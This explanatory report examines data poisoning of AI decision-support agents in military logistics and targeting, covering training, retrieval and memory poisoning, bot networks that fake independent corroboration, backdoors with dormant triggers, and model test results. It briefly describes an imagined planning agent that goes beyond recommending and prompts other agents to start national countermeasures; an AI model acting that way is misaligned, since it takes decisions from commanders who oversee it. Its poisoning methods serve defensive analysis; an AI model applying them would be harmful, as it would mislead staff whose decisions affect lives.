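# Data Poisoning by Adversarial Bots Against AI Agents in Military Decision Support

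## Military decision-support agents and the data they depend on

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that an AI system learns from, retrieves or stores, so that the system's output is wrong. Armed forces use AI to merge intelligence from many sources, plan supply movements and recommend courses of action. An adversary who gets false material into those intelligence sources may be able to distort the recommendations without breaking into a military network.

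The systems at issue are decision-support agents. A decision-support agent is an AI system that gathers data, uses software tools and recommends actions to a military staff, which keeps the formal decision. Decision support as such is much older than the current kind of AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI systems, date it to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on elaborate decision trees. Developers have since moved towards machine learning, in which a system picks up its patterns from large volumes of examples. (A hand-written rule can be wrong, but nobody outside the building can make it wrong by publishing web pages.)

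### From a question to a recommendation

A simple chatbot answers questions from patterns its model learned in training. An image classifier labels a picture, for example as "tank". A decision-support agent usually has a language model at its core, as a chatbot does, and may call an image classifier as a tool. But it works through a task in several steps, and what it finds at one step shapes the next.

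Some outputs are also easier to check than others. *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), points out that an operator can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data. No operator can look up whether a recommended course of action will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the recommendation was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

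*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example in which intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The agent retrieves intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model first fetches documents and then answers from them, so it need not have learned anything about the area beforehand. The analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby.

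An analyst picks one target and asks for strike options. To find them, the agent makes tool calls, in which it sends a query to another program (which aircraft are in range, say, or how large an area a given bomb affects) and gets back the result. Then new intelligence arrives that the target is about to move, and the analyst asks for the options again, using only forces already on station. To answer, the agent needs short-term memory of the target and the earlier work. Many agents also keep notes or records between tasks, so they can use their conclusions days later.

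The revised recommendation comes with a warning that the remaining munition has a larger blast radius. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians, and the commander decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that by this point the system has already framed the choice. Pfaff describes the same change more hopefully, as staff moving from assembling the picture to interpreting it. On either account, fewer people handle the raw reports, so fewer people could question a false one.

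### Systems in use

The best-documented system is Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have computers search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that Maven is better understood as a platform containing agents than as a single agent. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft and weapons for a strike. Maven Agent Studio gives users interactive assistants with access to their organisation's information and tools. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language model for these functions until 2026, when a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon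 work. Palantir expects to integrate other companies' models.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026 and which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, made Maven an everyday tool. A senior official said at a conference that about 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the same conference, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures describe pace and include no error rate, so they do not show whether false data ever reached a targeting cell.

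Logistics may be closer to what most agents will do than targeting, which gets more attention. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole military, put data scientists on its operations floor during the war. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, as saying that they built roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks. One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as cables on overflight restrictions. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows for the commander, including how many movements ran late, which used to be the work of four or five people.

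The Pentagon is adding agents on top of this. According to MeriTalk, the department unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026, a project to supply human-supervised agents for operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision workflows. The agents monitor operational systems continuously and deliver options to commanders within seconds, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a trade body. MyChesCo's *Pentagon Expands AI Targeting Tools Under New Acceleration Push* reports the department's assurance that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain responsible. A separate programme, Thunderforge, provides planning agents to US commands in the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, repeats a claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing. The figure deserves some caution because the same item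 does not name the testing organisation and promotes an eBook from Scale AI, an AI company with Pentagon contracts.

Personnel outside the command centres also build agents. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents. The department's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, says staff with no coding experience can make agents that draw on various data sources and carry out multi-step tasks, then share them with colleagues for immediate use. Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the mission and existing programmes continue.

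Much less is public about other countries. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, write that Russia, China and Israel are all adopting sophisticated decision-support systems, citing press reports of a Russian system for front-line decisions and a Chinese one that plans and coordinates mass air strikes. They add that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. The most detailed account is of Israel's systems, and it comes from disaffected insiders. +972 Magazine, as quoted in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, reported that early in the Gaza war the army let officers adopt kill lists from a system named Lavender without requiring them to examine the underlying raw intelligence. One source said the human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp".

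### What the agents read, and who can write it

In 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Many of these sources are the military's own, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists data brokers and social media among Maven's inputs. Stanley told Congress that his teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. That leaves little time to establish the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what anyone did to it on the way.

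An outsider's power to write to these sources varies a great deal.

| Data | Examples | Who outside the military can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Satellite and drone imagery, radar, flight paths, ship trackers | Commercial imagery firms; ships and aircraft that broadcast their own positions; an enemy who stages what the sensor sees |
| Intelligence reports | Intercepts, informants' accounts, diplomatic cables | Informants; people who suspect that someone is listening; allied and civilian agencies |
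| Logistics records | Cargo flows, stock levels, delivery times | Suppliers, carriers, port operators and their software vendors |
| Open-source material | News sites, social media, data-broker files | Almost anyone |
| Messages from other agents | Alerts, summaries, draft plans | Nobody directly; indirectly, anyone who reached the first agent's data |
| Training data | Web text, books, code, labelled images | Anyone who publishes online; labelling contractors; model developers |

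Ship trackers depend on merchant ships announcing their identity and position by radio, and a receiver records what the transmitter sends, true or false. Wood and colleagues list these signals, along with social media posts, among the inputs to MetaConstellation, another Palantir product. Many logistics records also come from outside companies. The share from outside will probably grow, because Stanley wants to trace supplies back to "before it's even in the government's hands" (quoted in Harper).

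Unlike the other data these agents depend on, most training data comes built into a commercial product. The language models in these systems were trained on web text, books and code long before any military customer received them, and the customer cannot easily inspect that training data.

### A staff made of agents

Messages from other agents are a small part of the data flow today, but they would be a very large part under a design in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen, a professor at Marine Corps University, and Matthew Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the American military staff still follows a Napoleonic pattern and is too slow. They would replace it with a smaller staff in which agents merge intelligence, refine threat assessments and recommend actions, while officers manage the agents, verify their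 recommendations and take over if the networks fail. They compare three arrangements, called Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and prefer the last.

In a companion essay, *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) imagine separate agents for intelligence, planning and logistics working on a war plan overnight. The agents propose options to one another, reject some, and send the rest to human planners in the morning. The essay opens with an invented incident, lasting minutes, in which a logistics agent detects that iron, copper and coal prices resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. It alerts an intelligence agent, which finds the evidence inconclusive, and a planning agent, which runs scenarios, looks for more open-source data and sends the humans a priority alert. The planning agent also goes beyond making recommendations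 by prompting other agents to begin national countermeasures.

It begins, though, with commodity prices, which outsiders can influence or misreport. The essay calls for data that is organised, accessible and "combat-ready", but does not address the possibility that somebody planted the pattern. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, and Dan Tadross leads its public sector business; the essay discloses that the company does substantial business with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's AI office supported the longer report. None of this makes the design wrong, but the promises made for it come partly from a vendor.

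In October, Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that US Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of AI agents.

### Three ways to poison an agent

An agent takes in data when developers train its model, when it looks something up, and when it saves a note for later. Poisoning takes a different form at each point. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the term "data poisoning" only for the poisoning of training data, which was the natural usage when models did little besides learn and classify. A wider sense that covers all three points is more useful for agents.

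Training-time poisoning corrupts the data that developers use to train a model or fine-tune it (adjust a trained model for a particular job). *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, gives the example of a surveillance classifier that learned from contaminated terrain data and might therefore misread the tactical features of a battlefield. Every copy of a poisoned model carries the damage. In the most worrying version, the poisoned data plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note research in which such behaviour survived standard safety measures, including red-teaming (authorised testing in which a team plays the adversary to find weaknesses).

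In retrieval poisoning, the attacker places false material where an agent will look it up while working, without altering the model itself. For example, a logistics agent might have to determine whether a port can receive a supply ship when several local news pages falsely report that a crane there has collapsed. The agent fetches the pages and recommends another port. A clean copy of the same model would make the same recommendation.

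Memory poisoning puts false material into the notes or records an agent keeps between tasks. If the agent in this example saves "port closed to heavy cargo", the note can still affect its advice next week, after the news pages have gone. The note may also look more trustworthy than the pages did, because it appears to be the agent's own finding.

Researchers usually measure all three forms by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended output appears. This rate depends heavily on what the attacker could access in the experiment. A high rate for an attacker with free access to the training set is little evidence of how well an attacker who can only post on the open web would do.

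### Neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection is text hidden in data that an AI system mistakes for an instruction, such as concealed text on a page telling the agent to disregard every other source on the port. The false crane report contains a wrong fact rather than a command. Both can arrive by the same route, even on the same page, but they need different defences. A system that perfectly separated commands from data would stop the injection but still accept the false report.

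Evasion means altering an input so that a sound model misclassifies it, as when a pattern painted on a launcher leads a classifier to label it a lorry. The training data and stored records remain clean, and the error ends when the launcher leaves the sensor's view. Spoofed sensor data is harder to classify. A false ship position that fools an operator for an hour resembles evasion, but if a database stores that position and an agent retrieves it a month later, it has become a poisoned record.

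Propaganda has to persuade people, but data poisoning can succeed if a machine retrieves the planted text or learns from it, even if no human ever reads it. The same false article can do both. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* separates operational poisoning, which affects military sensors and targeting systems, from content poisoning, which affects civilian data, and warns that mixed datasets complicate the legal position. Operational and content poisoning can merge when an agent reads social media alongside radar tracks.

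In much of the poisoning in question, the attacker writes in places open to the public and the military's own system collects the result. This does not require a conventional cyber intrusion, which is unauthorised entry into a computer system to steal, alter or disrupt, although an intruder could also poison data after getting in.

### Adversarial bots

An adversarial bot is an automated account, website or AI agent that an adversary runs to create or place false data. Intelligence services have long planted false reports by hand, but one operator with a language model can fill hundreds of sites with fluent text in many languages. This makes an agent more likely to find some of that text when it searches.

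The appearance of many sources probably matters more than the volume. Analysts trust a claim more when separate sources agree on it, and software built to imitate them assigns it higher confidence. A single operator can fake that agreement with twenty accounts that have different names, histories and writing styles. Bots can also post on harmless topics for months before an account carries anything false, and they can repost what a platform deletes. An AI agent, unlike an older script, can track which of its pages search engines pick up and rewrite the others to match.

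*AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), Bradley's main concern is protecting databases and intelligence systems from hostile autonomous agents that could change information from the inside unnoticed. Such an agent would first have to get into the system. Bots that post from outside can skip that step, but they cannot see the classified system they target, and their operators may never learn whether a recommendation changed.

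## How a false record becomes a wrong recommendation

Outside observers and the bots' operators mostly cannot see what a military system does with false data. Much of the writing on poisoned military agents is therefore threat analysis, in which analysts infer how someone could abuse a system from how it works. They can use this method to identify what an attack needs and where it would probably fail, but not how often attacks have been tried or have worked.

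### Six links in a chain

Suppose a logistics agent must judge whether a port has closed, and an adversary's bots falsely report that it has. Several things have to happen before a ship changes course. The bots have to post the report somewhere and keep it there, since platforms delete accounts. A military feed, or a data broker who supplies one, has to collect it. The agent has to retrieve it when someone asks about the port. (In training-time poisoning, a developer instead has to include the report in the training data, and the model has to learn from it.) The report then has to change the agent's estimate of whether the port has closed. The new estimate has to change the recommendation, because the attacker gains nothing if the agent finds closure slightly more likely but still recommends the port. Finally, the staff have to accept the recommendation.

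The chance that the whole attack works is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{collected}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed}) \times P(\text{carried}) \times P(\text{accepted})$$

Each factor after the first is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones have held. If every link held 80% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time. If one link held only 5% of the time and the others stayed at 80%, the total would fall to 1.6%. These figures are made up to show the arithmetic, but they illustrate why one strong check can be worth more than several mediocre ones.

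In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if an assistant stores a false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 in a set of 200 aimed at agents' actions. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had retrieved and acted on all 15, the attack would have succeeded only 7.5% of the time. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats retrieval as a diagnostic and not as a success in itself. This seems right, since a high success rate at one step is weak evidence that the whole attack will work.

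Poisoning attacks can fail at different stages. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), much of the agents' apparent resistance came from never retrieving the poisoned data. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents, attacks failed more often because the agent read the false claim, reasoned about it and rejected it. But an agent with no contrary evidence to hand adopted the claim. For the port, this suggests that a second way of checking, such as a satellite image or a call to the harbour office, may help more than making the agent more sceptical in general.

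The conditional probability in the formula matters a lot because an officer who checks the agent's claim by searching the web will find the same bot pages. If the agent has believed the report, the officer may be almost certain to accept it too, so the search is not an independent check.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1.6% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts are probably not independent, though, because the same safeguard, such as a rule that someone must confirm every closure with the port authority, can stop all of them.

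### The port in numbers

The link that bots are best suited to attack is belief, and a small calculation shows why. Say the agent starts with a 10% estimate that the port has closed and recommends another port if the estimate goes above 60%. Say also that a closure report is three times as likely to appear when the port is closed as when it is open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, is simplest in odds, where 10% is 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 3, so after *n* of them:

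$$\frac{P(\text{closed} \mid n \text{ reports})}{P(\text{open} \mid n \text{ reports})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 3^{n}$$

| Reports that the agent counts as independent | Odds of closure | Estimate | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | Keep the port |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | Keep the port |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Keep the port |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Reroute |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | Reroute |

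With four independent reports, the agent is therefore 90% confident that the port is closed, and it reroutes the ship. It should do so, because four separate sightings of a closed port are good evidence.

Now suppose that all four reports come from one bot operator who wrote a single claim and posted it under four names. Once the first copy exists, the operator will post the other three whether the port is open or closed. They multiply the odds by 1, which is to say that they add nothing. An agent that counts the four as one report stops at 25% and keeps the port. (An agent that knew the claim came from a hostile operator, who would have posted it either way, would not move from 10% at all. It can get to the right recommendation without recognising the lie, as long as it counts properly.)

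None of the four posts has to be especially convincing, since each carries the same modest weight as an honest report. The bots exploit the fact that the agent wrongly treats its sources as independent, and with these numbers they need only three names to do it.

### Why counting properly is hard

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that the content of reports is not always enough to distinguish copies from independent reports. For example, two reports, each 70% reliable, may agree on a question that starts at even odds. The right estimate is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first and about 85% if the two are independent. The wording may be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on wording can give the right estimate in both. The gap is much wider for the port, where the same four reports justify either 25% or 90%, so any single estimate must be off by at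 least 32.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Some models do worse than this limit requires. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested language models with false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to judge by. The 14-billion-parameter model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlet names. The smaller Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%, but three copies from a single outlet left its rate unchanged, so the increase depended on the different outlet names. Adding more copies did not always raise acceptance, and with ten copies phi4's rate fell back to 50%.

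Telling these two models that the copies all came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, accepted none of the lies once it was told this.

Newer models can also do the arithmetic. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, told models exactly how a set of reports depended on one another and compared the models' estimates with the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right, while two cheaper models were not. So the best models' weak point is probably missing information rather than reasoning. A bot operator does not disclose that twenty accounts share an owner, and a military system cannot give the model that information if it does not record provenance.

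Software can detect some copies. The text-matching tool that Metales and colleagues built linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the rewrites that three language models produced. It also matched 18.9% of 200,000 ordinary news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these copies came from wire services, shared ownership and syndication, so a filter that treated every copy as hostile would flag many legitimate articles. Detecting sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other remains an open problem, and a well-run bot network would operate this way.

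A blunt fix is to tell the agent to count each source once, however many reports it sends. However, Shao and colleagues found that this instruction made both of the strong models less accurate when several reports shared a source label but had independent errors. In the port example, four harbour pilots might each see the closed gates and tell the same news agency. An agent that counts the agency once stays at 25% and sends the ship to a closed port.

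Many real cases fall in between, as when four reporters each interview the same harbour master and take different notes. For these Bara gives a discount, in which *n* reports are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)}$$

independent ones. Here ρ is the share of each report's error that comes from the common source. If half of the error does, four reports are worth 1.6, and the port estimate comes to about 39%. (The discount is exact for the bell-curve errors in Bara's model and only an approximation for a yes-or-no question like this one.) The difficulty is that somebody has to know ρ.

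Intelligence staffs dealt with this problem long before language models. NATO's grading system scores the reliability of a source separately from the accuracy of the information. Corroboration raises the accuracy score, so an adversary can inflate it by repeating a claim under many false names.

### What the attacker might want

The port example assumes that the attacker wants one particular error. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes chosen outputs and leaves the rest accurate, from untargeted poisoning, which degrades a system's overall performance.

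Producing a specific wrong recommendation is the attacker's hardest aim. To send one convoy to one harbour, the attacker needs every step from the false record to the recommendation to work on the right day, and needs some idea of how the agent reaches its recommendations. It is easier to make the agent less reliable in general. Bots could spread false reports of closures and reopenings across dozens of ports and cause some of the agent's estimates to drift, though the attacker could not choose which.

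An attacker who only wants to delay a shipment can succeed without pushing the agent's estimate past the threshold that would change its recommendation. Two false reports that look independent bring the estimate to 50%. The agent still recommends the port, but an officer who sees that number may well hold the ship until someone reaches the harbour master. This check prevents the wrong answer but takes a day, and if the cargo is ammunition, a day's delay could be enough for the attacker.

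An attacker who wants the staff to lose trust in a system that works does not need stealth. Hershkovitz argues that even the suspicion of poisoning can lead commanders to slow down, overrule the system or abandon it. An adversary could plant a crude fake for the staff to find, or announce that it had poisoned the system. No false record would have to get past the first link or two. The staff would then lose the system's correct recommendations along with the wrong ones. The harm would depend on how good the system was.

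### When one agent's conclusion becomes another's evidence

The bots may need fewer than three names if the military's own agents repeat the claim. Suppose one false post raises the logistics agent's estimate of the chance that a port is closed to 25%, and the agent sends out an alert about a possible closure. An intelligence agent includes the alert in a regional summary without giving its source. The logistics agent retrieves the summary, counts it as a new report and raises its estimate to 50%. A planning agent then mentions the closure in a draft plan. The logistics agent reads that too, raises its estimate to 75% and recommends another port, even though every report traces back to the same post.

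Engineers who work on sensor networks described this loop more than twenty years ago. Bara states the underlying principle that reports derived from only one piece of evidence cannot together contain more information than that evidence does. To test what happens when a system ignores this, Bara had a small language model produce between 1 and 32 estimates from the same document about a fictional company's revenue. A method that treated the estimates as independent gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. The same method worked well when 16 estimates came from 16 separate documents.

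Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bara measured a strong correlation between the errors of repeated readings, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents sharing a model family, document collection or upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. It also finds that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible. If the agents in Jensen and Strohmeyer's proposed staff design share a model, their vetting of one another's options is a weaker check than it looks.

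However, a false claim can also get lost between steps. *SynChain* (2026) models an attack on computer-operating agents that must survive from one subtask to the next. The attack can fail at each handover, so its chance of success shrinks with every added step, and in the experiments it collapsed beyond three steps. Whether a staff of agents would amplify a false report or lose it probably depends on the design, above all on whether messages keep their sources attached. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that communication between agents is a largely understudied target, and that defences concentrate more on injection than on poisoning.

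### Poison that waits

Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning, in which a poisoned record has no visible effect until a wartime condition appears that peacetime tests do not include, such as a pattern on enemy vehicles or radio interference in combat. Hershkovitz concludes that a defender who does not know about the compromise cannot warn off or punish the attacker in advance, and that when the failure comes, in a crisis, it will look like ordinary model error.

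Laboratory work on backdoors supports the mechanism, but the strategic argument requires much more. An attacker would have to guess, perhaps years ahead, which model the military will be using, what its inputs will look like in war, and whether the backdoor will survive further training. Militaries also change models for reasons unrelated to backdoors. When the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude, any backdoor specific to Claude would have been removed too. The attacker also cannot test the backdoor on the real system, so its own commanders would be relying on a weapon that may not work. Hershkovitz claims that dormant poisoning also wears down readiness by skewing outputs long before any visible failure, which is hard to reconcile with a poison that stays fully concealed until war.

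False data can also lie dormant in an agent's retrieval sources or memory, which is easier to arrange than a backdoor in the model. False pages about a minor port can sit unread for years until a war makes the port important. A false note in an agent's memory likewise has no effect until a question on the subject brings it up, and Pulipaka and colleagues designed their attack around that delay. The attacker still has to predict what will be asked, but not which model the agent will use.

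### The INSS primer's layers and scenarios

Hershkovitz describes the subject as a "three-story building". The ground floor is the data layer, where information enters a system and developers check it or fail to. Above it is the algorithm layer, where training turns data into learned patterns. The top floor is the application layer, where people use the outputs to make decisions. In the port example, the placement, collection and retrieval of the bots' report belong to the data layer, learning and belief to the algorithm layer, and the recommendation and its acceptance to the application layer.

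The scheme is useful because it separates where damage enters from where it shows. A logistics officer may notice an odd recommendation at the top, while the cause lies with a data supplier the officer has never heard of. The scheme does not measure how likely this is, which requires a probability for each link in the chain.

The primer applies its framework to a long list of military scenarios, all worded as things that can or may happen.

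| Scenario in the primer | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Target-recognition models miss enemy forces or mislabel friendly ones | Inference. The experiment it describes put a sticker on an ordinary stop sign, which is evasion and not poisoning |
| A satellite-image classifier errs for months because nobody can check the ground | Inference |
| Cyber-defence models stop seeing certain attacks | Inference, with support from laboratory work on intrusion detection |
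| Forecasting models misallocate supplies or distort maintenance schedules | Inference, with support from laboratory work on statistical prediction |
| Corrupted scheduling and routing systems cause bottlenecks at ports and slow deployments | Inference |
| Dormant triggers activate during a crisis | Inference, with support from laboratory work on backdoors |

The primer presents four cases as real-world poisoning, but none is military and two are research demonstrations. In one demonstration, researchers showed how an attacker could corrupt Wikipedia snapshots and a large image collection. In the other, researchers corrupted a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Outside research, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network got links to its sites into Wikipedia articles. The Pravda case is closest to the concern here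 because a state-aligned operation placed material where AI systems collect it, but it shows only the early steps in the process, not a changed military recommendation.

This may explain an apparent contradiction in the primer. INSS summarises it as showing that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but the text describes attacks on the training of deployed language models as still "largely theoretical". Both can be true if the first statement is about placing false data and the second is about its effects.

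Hershkovitz cites the same Lieber Institute article in support of the target-recognition, satellite and logistics scenarios, and that article is itself threat analysis. A reader who counted each citation as separate confirmation would be making the same mistake the logistics agent made with the port reports.

In the logistics scenario, Hershkovitz expects poisoned forecasts to look like natural drift, the slow loss of accuracy that occurs anyway as conditions change. If that is right, a run of bad forecasts is only weak evidence of poisoning, and the lack of reported cases does little to show that it hasn't happened.

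## How data poisoning differs from a conventional cyber intrusion

A conventional cyber intrusion usually gives investigators somewhere to start, such as a stolen password or an unfamiliar program on a server. A current example is the reported data breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud-computing platform, covered in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026). Bots that post a false report of a port closure on a public website do not enter a system like Cloud One at all. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* says that American security organisations used to fear mainly that an adversary would steal their data, and now also fear that it will change how machines interpret that data.

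According to Hershkovitz, a conventional cyber operation usually needs access to a protected system, whereas poisoning needs only that an institution continue to download, scrape and look things up as usual.

| | Conventional intrusion | Poisoning from outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into a protected system | A place to publish that an agent or a model developer will read |
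| What changes | The victim's own files, software or accounts | The attacker's pages, or a public resource such as Wikipedia, which the victim then copies |
| Traces left | Logins, malware and odd traffic on the victim's network | Accounts, domains and posting times on other people's servers |
| Time to effect | Often immediate, though an intruder can wait for months | Perhaps hours for retrieval; months or years for training data |
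| Precision | High, since the intruder can pick a record and check the result | Low, since the poisoner rarely sees the question or the answer |
| Detection | Imperfect, but with established tools | Somebody has to compare the claim with the world |
| Attribution | Difficult, with leads from the intruder's tools and habits | Difficult, and somebody must first connect a bad recommendation to the bots |
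| Repair | Remove the intruder, close the gap, restore a clean copy | Block the pages and delete notes based on them; retrain or replace a poisoned model |

Poisoning is the weaker method in some of these rows. An intruder inside a logistics database can change one delivery date and confirm that the change worked, while a bot operator may never find out whether the poisoning did. But poisoning takes few resources to attempt and has a good chance of raising no alarm. Its advantage in avoiding attribution is smaller than it looks. Hershkovitz counts forensic attribution among the immature techniques, but bot accounts are public, so independent researchers can study them without asking a military for its logs.

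### Why the security tools report normal operation

When the logistics agent reads the false news report of a broken crane and recommends another port, the usual security checks find nothing wrong. The firewall, which controls the connections a network allows, records an ordinary request to a site the agent may read. The malware scanner finds no harmful code because the report is only prose. The access log shows the agent's own account opening the kind of records it opens every day. Checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed since it was stored, all match because the page was already false when it arrived. A digital signature would confirm only which outlet published it.

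These readings are all correct, because the tools check whether anybody did something without permission, and nobody did. Zero trust has the same limit. Under this effort, which has a 2027 deadline, the Pentagon aims to verify users and devices continually instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Bernstein reports that experts see zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state. Even a perfect version would establish who sent a request, but not whether the port has a working crane.

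Defenders can sometimes detect prompt injection because an agent that obeys a planted command may contact a server or open a file it has never accessed before. False data is harder to detect from the agent's behavior, because an agent that relies on it still acts as it should given that data.

Restoring a backup helps when the defender has a clean copy and knows its date. Suppose the agent's memory has nightly backups that go back 30 days, and the false note about the crane entered it 45 days ago. Every backup contains the note. Restoring an older archive would remove it, but would also erase 45 days of legitimate notes, and the agent might fetch the same news page and write the false note again. Plans and summaries that drew on the note would still contain the error. If the poisoning happened during training, the backup of the model is also poisoned, and retraining on the saved dataset would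 reintroduce the poison.

Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* that poisoned data can be extremely difficult or impossible to remove fully once a model has learned from it. Hershkovitz agrees that the remedies, such as making a model "unlearn" chosen examples, are immature and costly. This fairly describes training-time poisoning, but retrieval poisoning can be easier to repair than an intrusion. The hard part is detecting it. Once a defender blocks the false pages and clears the notes based on them, the agent recovers, and nobody has to search for a hidden way back into the network.

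### Where the contrast breaks down

The public cannot write to most military databases, so an adversary who wants to falsify one has to break in or recruit someone with write access. An intruder who changes 400 pallets of ammunition to 40 in a stock database has carried out a conventional intrusion, which also becomes retrieval poisoning when an agent looks up that figure. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a teaching case from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes an armed group whose cyber operation deletes or corrupts all the data at a state's central military command. Staff who rely on agents would notice a deletion within minutes because the agents would have nothing to retrieve, but careful corruption could go unnoticed because the agents would keep answering.

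The defender is better placed in the mixed case, where an attacker breaks in to poison the data, than when the poisoning comes purely from outside. The defender can find the break-in in the logs and use its date to choose a backup made before it.

An intruder can also help a poisoning campaign without altering any data. A bot operator's main limitation is not knowing what the agent reads. If an intruder copies the agent's list of sources and a week of its queries, the operator can then run the bots from outside with a good idea of where to post. To the defender, the theft would look like ordinary espionage. This combination may be the most worrying, because the theft leaves every military record intact and the later poisoning sets off no alarm.

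Some intrusions are designed to undermine trust. War on the Rocks' *Imagining a Cyber Surprise* describes a hypothetical "trust attack" on US defence personnel as the opening move of a conventional war, and discusses how China might use stolen government personnel records in one. Such an attack requires a break-in, but it is meant to make people doubt what they rely on, as is a crude fake planted for staff to find.

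An insider attack fits neither column of the table, because an engineer who adds false examples to a training set has permission to access it, and the log records their actions as authorised.

### Deception under a new name?

Retrieval poisoning resembles decoys and false radio traffic, which armies used long before they had computer networks to break into. In each case, the enemy collects false information, draws the wrong conclusion and acts on it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, describes how false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake during the Second World War. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from the real targets, and they did so without tampering with German aircraft.

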